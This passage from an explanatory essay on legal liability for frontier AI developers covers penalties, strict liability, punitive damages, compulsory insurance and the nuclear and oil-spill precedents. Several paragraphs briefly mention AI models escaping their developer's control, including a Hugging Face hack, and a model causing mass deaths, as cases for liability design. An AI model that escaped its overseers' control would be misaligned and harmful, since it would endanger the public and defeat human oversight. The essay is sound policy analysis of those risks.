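A state may also count many violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer that ignores its framework for 100 days has committed one violation or 100. Courts have found large numbers of violations under the Unfair Competition Law, which has a much lower cap of $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. However, misleading brochures are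 easier to count than security lapses, and a company can't plan around a total penalty that depends on how a judge will count violations.

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have capped some penalties at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the cap would have grown with the developer's spending. For violations that caused or imminently threatened serious harm, the cap was 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

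The frontier laws do not change developers' other liability, so a developer that pays Illinois a $1 million penalty could still owe injured people far more in damages. For large harms, the damages matter much more than the penalty.

### When liability works better than regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) uses four considerations to compare two ways of making people take care. A regulator can set safety rules in advance, or the law can make people pay after they cause harm.

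Companies often know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do. A developer's engineers, unlike a legislature, know which safeguards would slow a model down and which would cost almost nothing. This favors liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will choose the cheapest way of preventing it. Liability also costs less to administer, since courts get involved only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must visit careful companies too.

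The other two considerations favor regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or it may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread among many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. In either case it expects to pay for less harm than it causes.

By these tests, liability has a fair chance of working when a chatbot's own account posts a fake nude image, since the company is easy to identify and can afford the damages. It is much less suited to stolen weights, because victims would struggle to trace their losses to the theft and the total damage could exceed what the developer is worth.

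Shavell concluded that neither method is adequate alone for many risks and society should use both. The frontier laws do this in an unusual way. They draw on the developer's knowledge by letting it write its own framework, then treat departures from that framework as violations. That would be a sensible compromise if developers also expected to pay for the harm a weak framework allowed.

### A company that can't pay

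Shavell developed the point about inability to pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it might owe, so those damages don't fully deter it.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 million, and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safety program costing $20 million a year would prevent this. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the program is worth five times what it costs to society. But the developer can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, and it does better without the program. A law that doubled the damages to $20 billion wouldn't change this. The program would pay for itself only if the developer were worth more than $2 billion.

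A developer in this position also has little reason to buy insurance. A policy covering the whole $10 billion would cost at least $100 million a year, and nearly all of that would pay to protect other people.

Shavell also shows that negligence can sometimes give such a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability. Suppose a more modest program costs $4 million a year and lowers the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Under strict liability, the developer still pays if the accident happens, so the program cuts its expected loss from $5 million to $2 million. The developer would be spending $4 million to save $3 million, so it declines. Under negligence, a developer that adopts the program has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the accident happens. The same $4 million now saves it the whole $5 million, so it adopts the program. This depends on a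 court being able to tell, years later, what reasonable care would have been.

Investors value the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so these companies could pay for a $1 billion accident and probably a $10 billion one. But their value could fall quickly after a disaster, because much of it depends on expected future profits. Shavell's judgment-proof problem is most severe for smaller developers and for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

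### Strict liability

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The idea goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. An activity generally qualifies if it isn't in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

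The main advantage of strict liability for AI is that an injured person wouldn't have to prove what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when the evidence consists of training runs and test logs that outsiders can barely interpret. Strict liability also affects how much of a dangerous activity a company undertakes. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays nothing when its model causes harm, so it may train a dangerous model that nobody badly needs. If it had to pay regardless, it would have a reason not to train that model.

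Whether courts would treat advanced AI this way is uncertain. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad sued a shipper for nearly $1 million in cleanup costs after a tank car leaked a toxic and flammable chemical near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A developer whose weights were stolen would make the same argument about security. The argument is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, since California's complaint alleges that such models don't behave predictably and nobody can be sure that ordinary care would contain them.

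A legislature could settle the question by statute, as the EU has done for defective products, including software. But strict liability changes only who pays, so it can't increase the $500 million developer's assets or help victims who don't know whose model harmed them.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois liability bill, has proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases when the accident reveals a risk of something much worse. Courts normally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement here because the purpose is to charge the developer for a risk it imposed on everyone.

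Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, but no developer could pay $1 trillion, so the threat of ordinary damages has little effect. Suppose also that the same flaw has a 20 percent chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer pay $100 million on average for the larger risk, a court would add $500 million in punitive damages after the minor accident. The developer then has a reason to fix the flaw before release, and the court can still collect the money because the disaster has not happened.

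The Hugging Face hack is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but suggested what more capable models might do if they escaped. But a jury would have to estimate the chance that a similar escape would become a catastrophe, which is difficult because honest experts might differ by a factor of 100. In the example, the correct award could then be $50 million or $5 billion.

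The Constitution may be another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. A plaintiff could reply that the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused. Even if courts accepted that, the method works only when a flaw tends to cause small accidents before large ones, and there may be no small accident before someone steals a model's weights.

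### Making companies carry cover

A law can deal with the judgment-proof problem more directly by requiring financial assurance, which is proof that money for possible damage is available in advance through insurance, a bond or a deposit. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, with larger requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities.

The law needn't require insurance for the whole loss. If the $500 million developer had to insure itself for $2 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. Going without the safety program would then cost it $25 million, the premium plus its own expected loss of $5 million, so it would buy the $20 million program. Any requirement above $1.5 billion would have the same effect. But the insurer must be able to check that the program exists and lower the premium accordingly. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance compensates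 victims but doesn't make developers more careful.

There is good evidence that premiums can prevent harm. Michigan ended a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, leaving owners to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, so owners had a reason to replace them. However, a tank's age and material are much easier to check than a language model's behavior, and insurers had thousands of earlier leaks to learn from.

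American law requires the operator of a hazardous-waste landfill to show that it can pay to close the site safely and look after it for decades, so that the public doesn't have to pay if the company disappears. The operator must also have liability cover, generally $1 million for each sudden accident and $3 million for each gradual one. Those amounts date from the 1980s and have lost much of their value. A company with strong enough accounts can use them as proof that it can pay, instead of buying cover. This is cheap, but claims may go unpaid if the disaster that causes them also ruins the company.

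After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It makes the operator strictly liable, requires large ships to prove they can pay, and lets victims claim directly from the ship's insurer. In exchange, it usually limits the operator's liability. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the limit for an offshore facility was $75 million in damages, not counting cleanup costs. The limit doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and BP waived it. BP has put its total cost at more than $60 billion. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt, and the money that offshore operators had to prove they could pay, at most $150 million, would have covered hardly any of the cost.

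The same act has a fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, that can pay when nobody knows where the oil came from. A similar fund for AI could compensate hospitals and businesses that hackers attack with an unidentified model. Such a fund would do little to prevent attacks, because every developer would contribute whether or not it was careful.

### What nuclear insurance did

People have often compared AI disasters to nuclear accidents, and Congress has legislated on insurance for nuclear plants since 1957. At the time, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant, and companies wouldn't build plants without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act required companies to buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped liability at the sum of the two.

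The government has since withdrawn from that role for commercial reactors. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, operators must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, wherever the accident happened. This makes roughly $16 billion available in total. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims needn't prove negligence. Insurers and the industry paid about $71 million over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the largest American claim so far.

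The shared layer gives each operator a reason to worry about the others. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own institute to inspect plants, though the companies also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power. Ten frontier developers could similarly each agree to pay up to $1.5 billion after an accident at any of them. Victims could then draw on up to $15 billion, and a developer with excellent security would have a reason to complain about a rival with none.

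The drawback of this arrangement is the cap on liability. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If an American accident cost that much, operators would owe the first $16 billion and Congress would decide who paid the rest. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because victims got an assured fund in return. The Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths included no such fund. A cap is easier to defend when companies must carry coverage up to the limit, but it still leaves them with no financial reason to prevent damage above it.

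### What insurers did about AI

In 2025 and 2026, several insurers moved to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, published clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies starting in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

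Insurers worry most about many losses at once. An insurer can pay if one hospital's software makes a bad diagnosis, but if 10,000 hospitals use the same model and it makes the same mistake at all of them on the same day, the insurer may go bankrupt along with its customers.

Developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source put the figure lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, five times the larger estimate of OpenAI's cover.

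Some insurers saw a business opportunity in covering AI. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling policies in 2025 that pay when an AI system performs worse than promised. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched that year with a plan to combine safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. These products suit a shop whose chatbot offers a customer the wrong refund, but they come nowhere near covering the $1 billion harms in the frontier laws.

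If a legislature required $2 billion of insurance tomorrow, insurers might refuse to sell it. Refusal at any price may mean that an activity is too dangerous to allow, as supporters of the requirement could argue, but insurers also refuse risks because they are new. In 1957, they would have refused to cover a nuclear accident in full no matter how safe the plants were.

### Where money runs out

An insurer that can't estimate a risk may charge too much or too little, and either mistake affects safety. A deposit requires no estimate. Suppose a developer must place $1 billion in an account and gets it back, with interest, only if no harm occurs within ten years. The prospect of losing $1 billion gives it a reason to be careful. But if the money earns 4 percent in the account and the developer could have earned 10 percent by investing it, the deposit costs the developer $60 million a year, however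 safe its model is.

Only wealthy companies could afford this requirement. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry insurance or a bond, small producers caused less environmental damage but also produced less. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. This was a good trade for oil wells, but it would be a worse one for AI if the small companies were building harmless products or if the few remaining developers became powerful enough to resist regulation. A requirement based on dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, would spare most small developers.

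Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint about full liability. Suppose a university could publish a model that would save hospitals around the world $50 million and help criminals do $10 million of damage. The university would earn nothing from the hospitals but would have to pay for the damage, so it wouldn't publish. The developer of a hosted model can recover its insurance costs from customers. Full liability for open weights would therefore discourage some releases that do more good than harm, unless public money paid for part of the insurance.

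An insurer has to decide whether to cover an open-weight model before the weights are released. It can't reduce its losses later by telling the developer to withdraw the model, so it has a strong reason to ask for tests first. If the tests go badly, it can refuse cover or give the developer a 60-day cure period while the weights are still private and fixing the fault can still prevent harm.

If a model killed most of humanity, there would be no court to award damages and no insurer to pay them, so even a $10 trillion liability would give a developer no more reason to be careful. The people running the company would die too, which should matter more to them than any fine, but they may think the danger is remote or that a rival will build the model anyway. Weil's punitive damages and compulsory premiums can charge a developer for such a risk before the harm happens, but only if somebody can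 recognize the risk and estimate its size. When nobody can, a legislature that wants to prevent the loss has to rely on officials who can stop the activity beforehand.
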